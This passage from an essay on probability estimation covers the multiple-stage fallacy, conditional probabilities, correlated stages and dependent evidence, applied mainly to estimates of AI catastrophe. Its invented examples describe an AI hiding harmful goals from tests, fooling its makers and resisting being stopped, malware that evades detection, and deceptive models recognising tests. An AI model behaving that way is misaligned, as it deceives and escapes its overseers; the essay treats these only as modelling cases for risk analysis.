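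An argument for a high p(doom) can have the same structure. Someone might say that 24 things will change between AI systems weak enough for people to correct and systems too strong for that, and that an alignment method has to survive every change. Even if the method has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 29% chance of surviving them all. But people could once have argued in the same way that nobody would ever build an AI that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour all right. Image generators exist because these problems aren't separate, and a system that learns to solve one has learned much of what it needs to solve the others. The changes that threaten alignment may be separate, but someone who multiplies 24 probabilities without conditioning any of them has assumed that they are.

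The third part of the diagnosis is that authors treat optional stages as required, as in the takeover estimate that left out the possibility of a small group with an obedient AI. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mistake mattered much in Silver's case.

### Kaufman's defence

The most egregious case of the fallacy that Yudkowsky gave was *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, a web page by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Cryonics is the freezing of people's brains in the hope that a future society will revive them. Kaufman listed what could go wrong between signing up and being revived, and gave each failure a probability. In an early version of the list, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, the combined chance of failure was 99.82%, leaving a 1 in 567 chance of success. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) mentions odds of success from other people's lists that range from 1:4 to 1:435.

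Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, responds to these charges. He says his numbers were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He used a single chain because he saw only one likely route to revival, scanning the brain and running the person as a computer simulation. He put the chance of reviving the body physically at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

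He partly concedes the point about avoiding extreme numbers. The "other" entries in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure on their own. Deleting them would have quadrupled his estimate to about 1 in 140, but the web page used a threshold of 1:33, so the answer would still have been no. He says he had fixed the problem by a later version, and that Yudkowsky objected to that one too.

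He concedes the most on how hard it is to imagine being surprised. He had tried to do so when he judged it unlikely that simulating him would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he accepts that nobody does this perfectly and calls that a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman's spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, shows conditioning in practice. One stage could fail because nobody in the future wanted to run the person in simulation. A commenter asked whether this shouldn't be less likely once somebody had cared enough to want the information in the brain. Kaufman replied that a future society might extract the information without running the person at all, or run them only long enough to answer a few questions. Both points are good, and neither would have come up if the spreadsheet had contained only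 a total.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a deeper problem, which is that success at the early stages should change the estimates for the later ones. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well through freezing and storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful. Someone would then be much more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the later chances of failure should fall. Kaufman had about 30 entries, and the commenter doubted that anyone could adjust each of them properly for the success of all the others.

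### A method or a misuse?

Yudkowsky advises against multiplying stages at all and says he has never reasoned this way. But the chain rule is always true, so the equation itself contains no fallacy. An author can still go wrong by failing to condition the numbers on the earlier stages, or by counting a stage as required when it isn't. Readers who remember only the name "multiple-stage fallacy" may dismiss any estimate with several factors without checking for either mistake.

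Kaufman also argues that two examples, one of them his own disputed page, are too few to condemn a technique. His counterexample is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many website visitors will buy something. Suppose 1,000 people visit, 200 of them open an account, and 50 of those make a purchase. The rates are 20% and 25%, and their product is 5%. Kaufman says estimates built this way do much better than a direct guess at the overall rate.

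I find the counterexample only half convincing. A funnel works because its rates are conditional. The 25% is a share of the people who opened an account, so the business has already measured the number that Silver had to imagine. No one has comparable data on how often civilizations that build advanced AI lose control of it. The funnel shows that multiplication is sound when the conditional rates are good, but it doesn't show that people can produce good conditional rates by thinking.

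So "fallacy" fairly describes a misuse of the method, not the method itself. The misuse is natural because the number that comes to mind for each stage is usually the unconditional probability and is seldom above 95%. A low product of many stages therefore deserves suspicion until its author has shown how the later estimates are conditioned on the earlier stages. The same applies to a high p(doom) derived from a low product for survival.

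### The conjunction fallacy

Yudkowsky originally called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who commit it often say they are guarding against the conjunction fallacy. The conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, seems to be the opposite error. If people overrate conjunctions, multiplying the probabilities of the parts should correct for this.

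Tversky and Kahneman (1983) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

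In case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group was asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training helped in the plainest version of the test, where 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

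The effect also appears in forecasts. In October 1980, 93 people ranked the likelihood of possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. A 1982 experiment tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but adding a plausible cause made the outcome seem more than three times as likely.

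Tversky and Kahneman had designed these problems to provoke errors, so the percentages don't tell us how often people make them in ordinary life. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, used a more neutral task. She asked people to choose between gambles on coloured marbles:

- drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a probability of 50%
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a probability of 48%
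- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a probability of 52%

Most people preferred the seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the "at least once" gamble, so they chose the less likely event both times. They judged the probability of the whole event to be too close to that of one of its parts, which was 90% for the seven in a row and 10% for the "at least once" gamble.

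This explains how people can overrate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole and still get too low a figure when they multiply. Someone judging the whole chain starts from the probability of a typical link, or from how good the story is, and doesn't adjust down far enough. Someone multiplying makes the full adjustment, but may start from stage estimates that are too low. Suppose each of seven stages has a true conditional probability of 90%, so the right answer is 48%. A person who judges the whole by feel might say 65%. A person who cautiously gives each stage 80% and multiplies avoids the conjunction fallacy but gets 21%.

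The marble draws are also independent, unlike the stages of most real chains. If a burglar has a 90% chance with each of ten locks, and the locks are independent, he has a 35% chance of opening them all. But anyone who had watched him open nine would expect him to open the tenth. People's tendency to assign high probabilities to chains may partly be a sensible habit, learned from cases where success at one stage is evidence of skill at the next, though this is a conjecture.

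### Unpacking and decomposition

Splitting an outcome into stages that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, while splitting it into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, tends to raise it. Psychologists call the second kind of splitting "unpacking".

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems", and experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Other mechanics saw a version with three branches missing. They should have moved all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but their estimate for it rose by only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did worse. Presenting one branch as two separate branches also made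 it seem more important.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explained such results with a general theory that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but the longer description tends to get a higher probability. Unpacking the alternative into specific cases makes the original claim seem less likely. However, later experiments found that listing untypical examples can lower the judged probability of the whole.

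An author can therefore push an estimate either way without stating anything false. Listing twelve routes to catastrophe will make p(doom) look higher than "catastrophe by any route" would, and listing twelve ways for a takeover attempt to fail will make it look lower. Kaufman's list was open to this bias too, because each entry was a way for cryonics to fail. Kaufman gives a quick test for this bias. Someone who says 50% for "we go to war", 50% for "we go to war with Russia" and 50% for "we go to war with China" has contradicted herself, unless she thinks that any war would be against both.

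There is some evidence that estimating the parts first makes people more consistent. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When another group first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Asking how many out of 100 men, instead of what percentage, lowered it to 25%, and making both changes lowered it to 11%. The same counting should work for AI risk if the estimator imagines 100 possible futures.

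But consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. A student can put the men with heart attacks at 40% and the older men with heart attacks at 30%, and be badly wrong about both. Silver's numbers were consistent too. The fault-tree experiments also give little reason to hope that more detail will help, because adding detail had only small effects on people's judgements, and people barely noticed what was missing. Kaufman's report about funnels does address accuracy, but in cases where businesses have data on each step. For one-off events like an AI catastrophe, the main argument for decomposition is that it exposes the reasoning to criticism.

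### How to run the check

Before multiplying anything, the assessor writes down a direct estimate of the probability of the whole outcome, because it is hard to make an honest one after seeing the product. The assessor then takes the stages in order. For each stage, they suppose that all the earlier ones have happened and write down what they would have learned from them before choosing a probability.

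Here is an invented estimate of one route to catastrophe by 2050, with the author's first guesses and her second attempt.

| Stage | First guess | What she would have learned from the earlier stages | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company builds AI that can run large organizations | 50% | nothing yet | 50% |
| The AI has harmful goals that tests don't reveal | 30% | researchers have had years to study weaker versions | 20% |
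| The company deploys it widely | 50% | the AI is very useful and has passed its tests | 90% |
| Nobody can stop it when it acts on those goals | 20% | it has already fooled its makers, and many organizations depend on it | 40% |
| Product | 1.5% | | 3.6% |

One estimate went down and two went up. The written reasons matter more than the new total because a critic can now dispute them, for example by arguing that an AI able to run organizations could arrive suddenly, without years of weaker versions to study.

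The next check is to estimate some of the stages in a different order. The chain rule holds for any order, so the product should stay the same. Suppose the author swaps the middle two. Given that the AI exists, she puts the chance of wide deployment at 80%. Given that the company has deployed it, she puts the chance of hidden harmful goals at only 10%, because companies test their systems before they release them. The two stages now multiply to 8%, but in the original order they multiplied to 18% (20% × 90%).

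At least one of her four numbers must be wrong, and the mismatch helps her find it. Testing holds back systems whose faults show up in tests, but this stage is about faults that don't, so deployment is no evidence that a system lacks them. If 80% of these AIs are widely deployed, and 18% are widely deployed and have hidden harmful goals, then 18/80, or 22.5%, of the deployed systems have such goals. She can raise the 10%, or she may decide that 10% was right and her original 20% was too high.

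Nobody can check every pair of stages in a long list, which is a good reason to keep the list short. It also helps to merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them as one. If the total rises sharply whenever stages are merged, the estimate depends partly on how many stages were used.

Finally, she can compare the product with her direct judgement. If she had written down 15%, about four times the 3.6%, and the first stage stays at 50%, the other three have to multiply to 30%. Keeping deployment at 90%, she could get there with 50% for hidden harmful goals and 67% for nobody being able to stop the AI. If those numbers seem believable, her stage estimates were too low. If they seem absurd, the 15% may have included other routes to catastrophe, or it may have come from a vivid story, like the invasion of Poland. The same comparison works when the direct judgement is lower than the product.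 If she averaged the two figures, she would get about 9% but still not know which mistake she had made.

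## Measuring how far the stages depend on shared assumptions

It is hard to revise the probability of every stage in light of the earlier ones, and few people will do it well five or six times in a row. When one stage makes the next more likely, the reason is usually some unknown fact that affects the probability of both, such as how hard it is to make powerful AI do what its makers want. Instead of revising each stage by hand, the estimator can often include that fact as a variable in the calculation, which then accounts for the dependence between stages.

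### Two possible worlds

Suppose a catastrophe requires five stages, and we don't know whether the world is dangerous or safe but consider the two equally likely. Once the earlier stages have happened, each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 possible futures are dangerous, and each of the five stages has a 90% chance of happening in them. All five stages then happen in 59% of the dangerous futures (0.9⁵), which makes about 295 catastrophes. In the 500 safe futures, each stage has a 30% chance, so all five happen in 0.24% of them (0.3⁵), which adds about one more. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 29.6%. This is nearly four times the 7.8% found by multiplying the stages' overall chances, which are 60% each.

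The chain rule also gives 29.6% if the conditional probabilities are right. They are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, rising with each stage that happens, as Trump's chances did. Few people would arrive at that sequence by intuition, but someone who thinks in terms of the two worlds needs only the 50%, the 90% and the 30%.

If humanity's survival instead required all five of these things to go right, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give a 92% chance of doom, when the correct figure is 70%.

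The size of the error depends on how much the two worlds differ. In every row below, each stage still has a 60% chance when considered alone.

| Chance of each stage in the dangerous world | Chance in the safe world | Naive product | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 50% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 40% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| 90% | 30% | 7.8% | 29.6% |

So a shared fact does little harm if it barely changes the stages, or if the estimator is nearly sure of it already.

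### The covariance between two stages

For two stages there is a general formula. Let X be the chance of the first stage and Y the chance of the second given the first, where both depend on what the world is like. Then

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is the average, across the possible worlds, of X's deviation from its mean multiplied by Y's deviation from its mean. In the dangerous world both chances are 0.3 above their means, and in the safe world both are 0.3 below. The product is 0.09 in each world, so the covariance is 0.09. The probability of both stages is therefore 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%, which is also 60% × 75%.

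The covariance between two stages can be negative. For example, if AI turns out to be obviously hard to control, governments may take more care over who deploys it. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the first stage has a 90% chance and the second 30%, and in the other, the first has 30% and the second 90%. The covariance is then −0.09, and the probability of both stages is 27%. Multiplying their average probabilities of 60% would give 36%.

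Nuclear engineers call a version of this problem the "state-of-knowledge correlation". A plant may have two identical valves whose failure rates are estimated from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for both. Suppose the true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, for a mean of 1%. Squaring the mean gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both valves fail, but averaging the two squares gives 1.8 in 10,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells plant operators to include this effect in their calculations or justify leaving it out.

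People who model AI risk have no such rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and it calls this assumption "rarely justified". It gives the example of cyberattacks, where an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

### What a simulation assumes

Many modellers give each stage a range instead of a single number and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each stage's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of totals, which looks like a thorough treatment of uncertainty.

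But a program that draws each stage separately treats the stages' probabilities as independent. In the two-world example, it would in effect flip a new coin for each stage to choose between 90% and 30%. All five coins would agree in only one run out of 16, on average. The other 15 runs would describe worlds that can't exist, where AI is hard to control at the second stage, say, and easy to control at the third. The average total would settle at 7.8%, and doing more runs wouldn't correct it.

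Modellers can fix this by flipping one coin per run and using the result for every stage. Half of the runs then give 59%, half give 0.24%, and the average is 29.6%. If the stages are less strongly linked, modellers can use a copula, a mathematical function that makes separate random draws tend to rise and fall together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk.

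### Froolow's simulation

In "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), the health economist Froolow drew the probability of each stage separately. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for their probabilities of the stages in Carlsmith's argument, but without Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer for the first stage, another's for the second, and so on, and multiplied them. The main estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was 1.6%.

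Low probabilities reduce a product more than high ones can raise it. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%. About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, whereas an ordinary average of those totals would be about 9.6%. Calculating the geometric mean involves converting each of n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. Froolow preferred this method because 99% and 99.99% have nearly the same effect on an ordinary mean, though someone who estimates 99.99% thinks failure is a hundred times less likely. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million estimate should have more than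 a negligible effect on the result.

Several readers objected that anyone who has to make a decision needs the ordinary mean. In the two-world example, the totals are 59% and 0.24%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 5.6%. But the catastrophe happens in 296 futures out of 1,000, which matches the ordinary mean. Someone who trusted the 5.6% would be willing to sell a bet that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $10, and would lose about $20 per bet on average. The geometric mean of odds may be a good way to pool several people's forecasts, but when the probabilities belong to different worlds we might be in, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean.

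Other readers objected that the draws shouldn't be independent. Suppose one person gives all six stages 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying the stages gives one in a million for the first person and 94% for the second. If we think one of them is right about every stage but have no idea which, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each stage gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the 10% answers.

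Froolow called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk, and answered it with data. The respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but mostly in the stage about how hard alignment is, and merging some of the stages left the general pattern in place. Froolow also worked out what happens when each person's six answers stay together:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
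| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the comparison is rough. Froolow thought correlation might be lowering the result by about half, which is tolerable when opinions differ by factors of ten or more. That is reasonable, but the table also shows that most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, not from anything learned about chains of uncertain stages. The headline figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each stage, which a reader had asked about, raised it to about 7%.

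Froolow replied that either average is defensible and that the distribution matters more than any single number. If a house has a 10% risk of fire because one builder's houses have a 50% risk and everyone else's have 1%, the owner should first find out who built it. This is good advice, but the survey can't supply the distribution needed to follow it. One respondent may answer 50% because she thinks the outcome is a coin toss, and another because he can't decide whether the risk is 1% or 99%. The simulation treats these answers identically, though only the second reflects uncertainty about whether the world is safe or dangerous.

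### Correlation between people and between events

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his six stages, and *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for correlations among them. In 13 of the 15 pairs of stages, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one stage tended to give a higher probability to the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the rest, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

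The post's author warns readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same few people, and the author wonders whether the post would have included the result if it had gone the other way. One reviewer had given 95% to a group of stages together, and the author split such figures evenly between stages, which gave that reviewer about 97% or 98% on five of the six stages. In a small sample, one person with such high estimates for nearly every stage can make many of the correlations positive.

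Even a solid correlation between people's answers would not show that the events are correlated. If an optimist and a pessimist each give probabilities for a friend passing an exam, a football team winning and the weekend being dry, their answers will be correlated, though the three events are unrelated. Events can also be dependent when the answers show no correlation. If ten reviewers all understand the two-world example and all answer 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, their answers don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure, but the stages are strongly dependent.

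The correlation between people does matter to someone who is unsure whom to believe, because whether the pessimists are right is then an unknown that affects every stage. If the first three stages happen, and only the pessimists expected them, the pessimists' estimate for the fourth stage deserves more weight. The 2023 post argues that people find this adjustment especially hard because, even when they can see that people with a rival view have predicted well, they can't think the way those people do.

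It also suggests why one person's estimates for different stages might move together. Someone who believes that companies usually follow their incentives will expect them both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability will think alignment is harder and a takeover easier. A critic can argue with beliefs like these more easily than with a general mood.

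Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, published by AI Impacts, guesses that people first decide how doomed we are and then answer each specific question to match. He started from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected the worst damage and had the least faith in current efforts to prevent it were also the most opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, though one might expect them to be the most interested in exploring it. He lists nine questions about AI, including how soon it will arrive, how hard it is to teach it values and how hard it is to govern, and has the impression that many people's answers are more correlated than the subject warrants.

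He says he has no good evidence for this. Some of the answers should be correlated, but people disagree about which ones. He checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers didn't look correlated. He wasn't sure whether that meant the researchers had detailed views or no view at all.

If he is right about even some estimators, their errors compound. Suppose each of five stages has an independent 60% chance, so the correct total is 7.8%. A gloomy person who says 66% every time gets 12.5%, and a cheerful one who says 54% gets 4.6%, though each is off by only six percentage points per stage. A mood that affects every estimate is a different problem from a fact that affects every stage. Conditioning on the earlier stages won't remove the mood's effect, but asking for a separate reason for each number might.

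### Putting the shared fact into the model

The simplest remedy is to name the shared fact, assign a probability to each of its possible values, and estimate the stages separately for each value. In the invented estimate below, the shared fact is whether alignment is easy (60%) or hard (40%).

| Stage | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A powerful AI has harmful goals | 10% | 70% | 34% |
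| Its makers fail to notice | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Nobody can stop it | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Product | 0.6% | 21% | 4.7% |

The total is 60% × 0.6% + 40% × 21%, or 8.8%. Multiplying the averages gives 4.7%, just over half as much. The method works only if the named fact accounts for most of the connection between the stages. If the estimator still thinks that one stage makes the next more likely within the "hard" column, she has to condition the numbers in that column on the earlier stages too.

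When several facts matter and each affects only some of the stages, a Bayesian network can represent these dependencies. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents its attack scenarios this way, partly to make its assumptions easy to see.

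A network for the malware example needs three nodes. The first is whether an AI system is highly skilled at hacking; suppose the chance of that is 30%. Arrows run from this node to "writes working malware" (80% if skilled, 20% if not) and "evades detection" (70% if skilled, 10% if not). The chance that the system does both is 30% × 80% × 70% + 70% × 20% × 10%, or 18.2%. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two steps as if they were independent would give 38% × 28%, or 10.6%. The network can also be updated with evidence. If testers find that the system does write working malware, the probability that it is skilled rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability that it evades detection rises from 28% to 48%.

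The number of probabilities a network needs grows quickly as links are added. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, that ten parameters form 45, and that modelling the links can introduce new parameters too uncertain to make the exercise worthwhile. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Some modellers avoid part of the problem when they choose their stages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) leaves out steps that would create dependencies, as well as steps that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers.

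Engineers have a cheaper device for backup systems, which often fail together because of a common cause, such as a flood that reaches every pump. They estimate what share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and call this share the beta factor. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example that shows why it matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if they are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. With a beta factor of β and a failure probability of p for each of n safeguards,

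P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If β is 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is less than one in ten billion. The chance that all ten safeguards fail is therefore about 1%, which is a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce this risk, but halving β would halve it.

Nuclear engineers have records of how often identical pumps have failed together, but no such records exist for methods of aligning advanced AI. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. This makes values of β close to zero hard to defend, though it doesn't establish a specific value.

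### Reporting a range

Estimators often test a result by moving one stage at a time between a low and a high value while holding the others fixed. In the alignment example, the stage that matters most in this test is whether the AI has harmful goals. Moving it from 10% to 70%, with the other two at their averages, raises the total from 1.4% to 9.6%. But the 9.6% total describes a world where alignment is hard enough to give most powerful AIs harmful goals, yet those goals are no harder than average for their makers to notice. If the estimator instead changes the shared assumption about how hard alignment is, all three stages move together and the total ranges from 0.6% to 21%.

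Only the stages that the assumption affects should change. If the chance of stopping a harmful AI depends on computer security and not on alignment, it should stay at 38% in both worlds, and the range narrows to between 0.8% and 16%. Setting every stage to its highest value at once, with no common reason for them to be high, makes the range too wide.

The ends of this range are conditional probabilities, so neither is a p(doom) for someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is. Her own total varies less. If she could reasonably put the chance that alignment is hard anywhere from 20% to 60%, her p(doom) is between 4.7% and 12.8%. She might therefore report "about 9%, based on a 40% chance that alignment is hard (21% risk) and a 60% chance that it is easy (0.6% risk)". A reader who is 80% sure that alignment is hard can substitute that probability and get 17% without revising any of the stages.

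## Combining pieces of evidence that share a source

Multiplying Bayes factors runs into the same problem as multiplying the probabilities of stages, because anything two pieces of evidence have in common can make both misleading at once. Conditioning each new Bayes factor on the evidence already used corrects for this.

The exact rule comes from applying Bayes' theorem to one item at a time. For a claim H and two pieces of evidence,

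odds after both = prior odds × P(E1|H)/P(E1|not H) × P(E2|H and E1)/P(E2|not H and E1)

A third item would need a factor conditional on the first two, and so on. Like the chain rule, this assumes nothing about independence.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say there will be a storm tomorrow. You start with a 50% probability of a storm. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and we can infer from the example's numbers that each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Alex's report then has a Bayes factor of about 2.1 and raises the probability to 68%. If Jessie heard a separate forecast, her report has the same Bayes factor and raises the probability to 82%.

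Now suppose she heard the same forecast as Alex. Given what Alex said, she has a 76% chance of predicting a storm if one is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. Her factor is 76/50, or about 1.5, which raises your probability of a storm to 76%. Her report still helps because Alex might have misheard, but it can only confirm what the forecast was. If ten friends had all heard that forecast and predicted a storm, you would be practically certain what the forecast was, but your probability of a storm would be only 80%, because forecasts are right 80% of the time. If each had heard a separate forecast, the odds of a storm would be nearly 1,900 to 1.

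### How many independent reports the evidence is worth

Hardly anyone can say how likely a tenth report was given the first nine. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, offer a way round this, by working out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is equivalent to. In the simplest case, k equally correlated sources are worth

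n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two sources' errors. (The estimates themselves will be correlated anyway, if they are any good, because they are all near the truth.)

The formula assumes that each source estimates the same quantity, and that the errors are jointly normal with a mean of zero and the same variance σ². Since nothing distinguishes one source from another, the best way to combine them is to average them. The sum of the k errors has a variance made up of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent sources would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

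In the same model, if all the sources give the same reading, the logarithm of their joint Bayes factor is n times the logarithm of the Bayes factor for one source. Ten reports, each of which would double the odds on its own, therefore multiply the odds by 2ⁿ. The table starts from even odds.

| Correlation between errors | Ten reports are worth | Odds after ten reports | Most that any number of reports could give |
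| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call negligible, cuts the odds from 1,024 to 38. The last column follows because n approaches 1/ρ as the number of sources grows, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually adds. At a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh report multiplies the odds by about 1.01.

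The formula is less reliable for yes-or-no reports. In the storm example, the correlation between the friends' errors is 0.26. For two friends, the formula gives a joint factor of 3.3, close to the exact answer of 3.25, but for ten friends it gives about 9 when the exact answer is 4. It is safer to include the chance of a shared mistake in the calculation when that mistake could spoil every report.

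### Ten papers about deceptive models

In an invented case, ten papers report that AI models deceived the people testing them. The developers trained all the models by much the same method, and the researchers used versions of the same test scenario. The claim to be assessed is that advanced AI systems in general tend to learn deception.

Suppose each paper has an 80% chance of finding deception if the claim is true. If the claim is false, suppose there is a 50% chance that the papers share some quirk, in the training or in the scenario, that brings out deception anyway. Each paper then has a 75% chance of finding deception with the quirk and a 5% chance without it, which averages to 40%. The first paper's finding therefore has a Bayes factor of 2 (80% divided by 40%).

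Once that paper is out, someone who assumes the claim is false should be about 94% sure that there is a quirk. They should therefore give the second paper a 71% chance of finding deception, so its Bayes factor is only 80/71, or 1.13. The ten papers have a combined Bayes factor of 3.8.

An eleventh paper of the same kind would add a factor of about 1.07. One that lacked the suspected quirk, and whose own possible flaws were unrelated to it, would double the odds again. What counts as a different kind of paper depends on what a sceptic blames for the earlier results:

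- If the sceptic blames the way one lab scores its transcripts, a replication by another lab is informative even if it copies everything else.
- If the training method is the suspect, another lab using the same method adds little, and a model trained in a different way adds a lot.
- If the scenario practically scripts the deception, researchers need to look for deception in ordinary use.

Evidence about the mechanism can help with all of these. Researchers might remove the suspected quirk and see whether the deception persists, or trace the behaviour to something inside the model. But if an experiment ruled out the quirk with certainty, the same arithmetic would give each of the ten papers a factor of 80/5, or 16, and the ten together a factor of about a trillion. That figure is not credible, because the 5% treats all other sources of error as independent across the papers, and some of them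 are probably shared too.

Reassuring results need the same treatment. Suppose ten papers find no deception, but all use tests that a deceptive model might recognize as tests. With the same numbers reversed, someone who starts at 50% and halves the odds ten times ends at 0.1%, while someone who allows for the shared weakness ends at 21%. A clean result from a test the model couldn't tell from real work would then lower the estimate much more than an eleventh clean result from the same tests, which would barely change it.

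Expert opinions are harder to weigh than papers, because an expert may already have corrected for shared sources. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie and reports only his own conclusion. How much weight his conclusion deserves depends on whether he noticed that they had heard the same forecast. Whoever builds the Bayesian network has to make an assumption about that. An AI researcher who gives a p(doom) after reading the ten papers is in Danny's position, so it is worth asking her how she counted them.

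### Sally Clark and the Rootclaim debate

The paediatrician Roy Meadow calculated the figure of 1 in 73 million used against Sally Clark by squaring an estimated rate of cot death of 1 in 8,543. He ignored the family as a shared source, though brothers have genes and a home in common.

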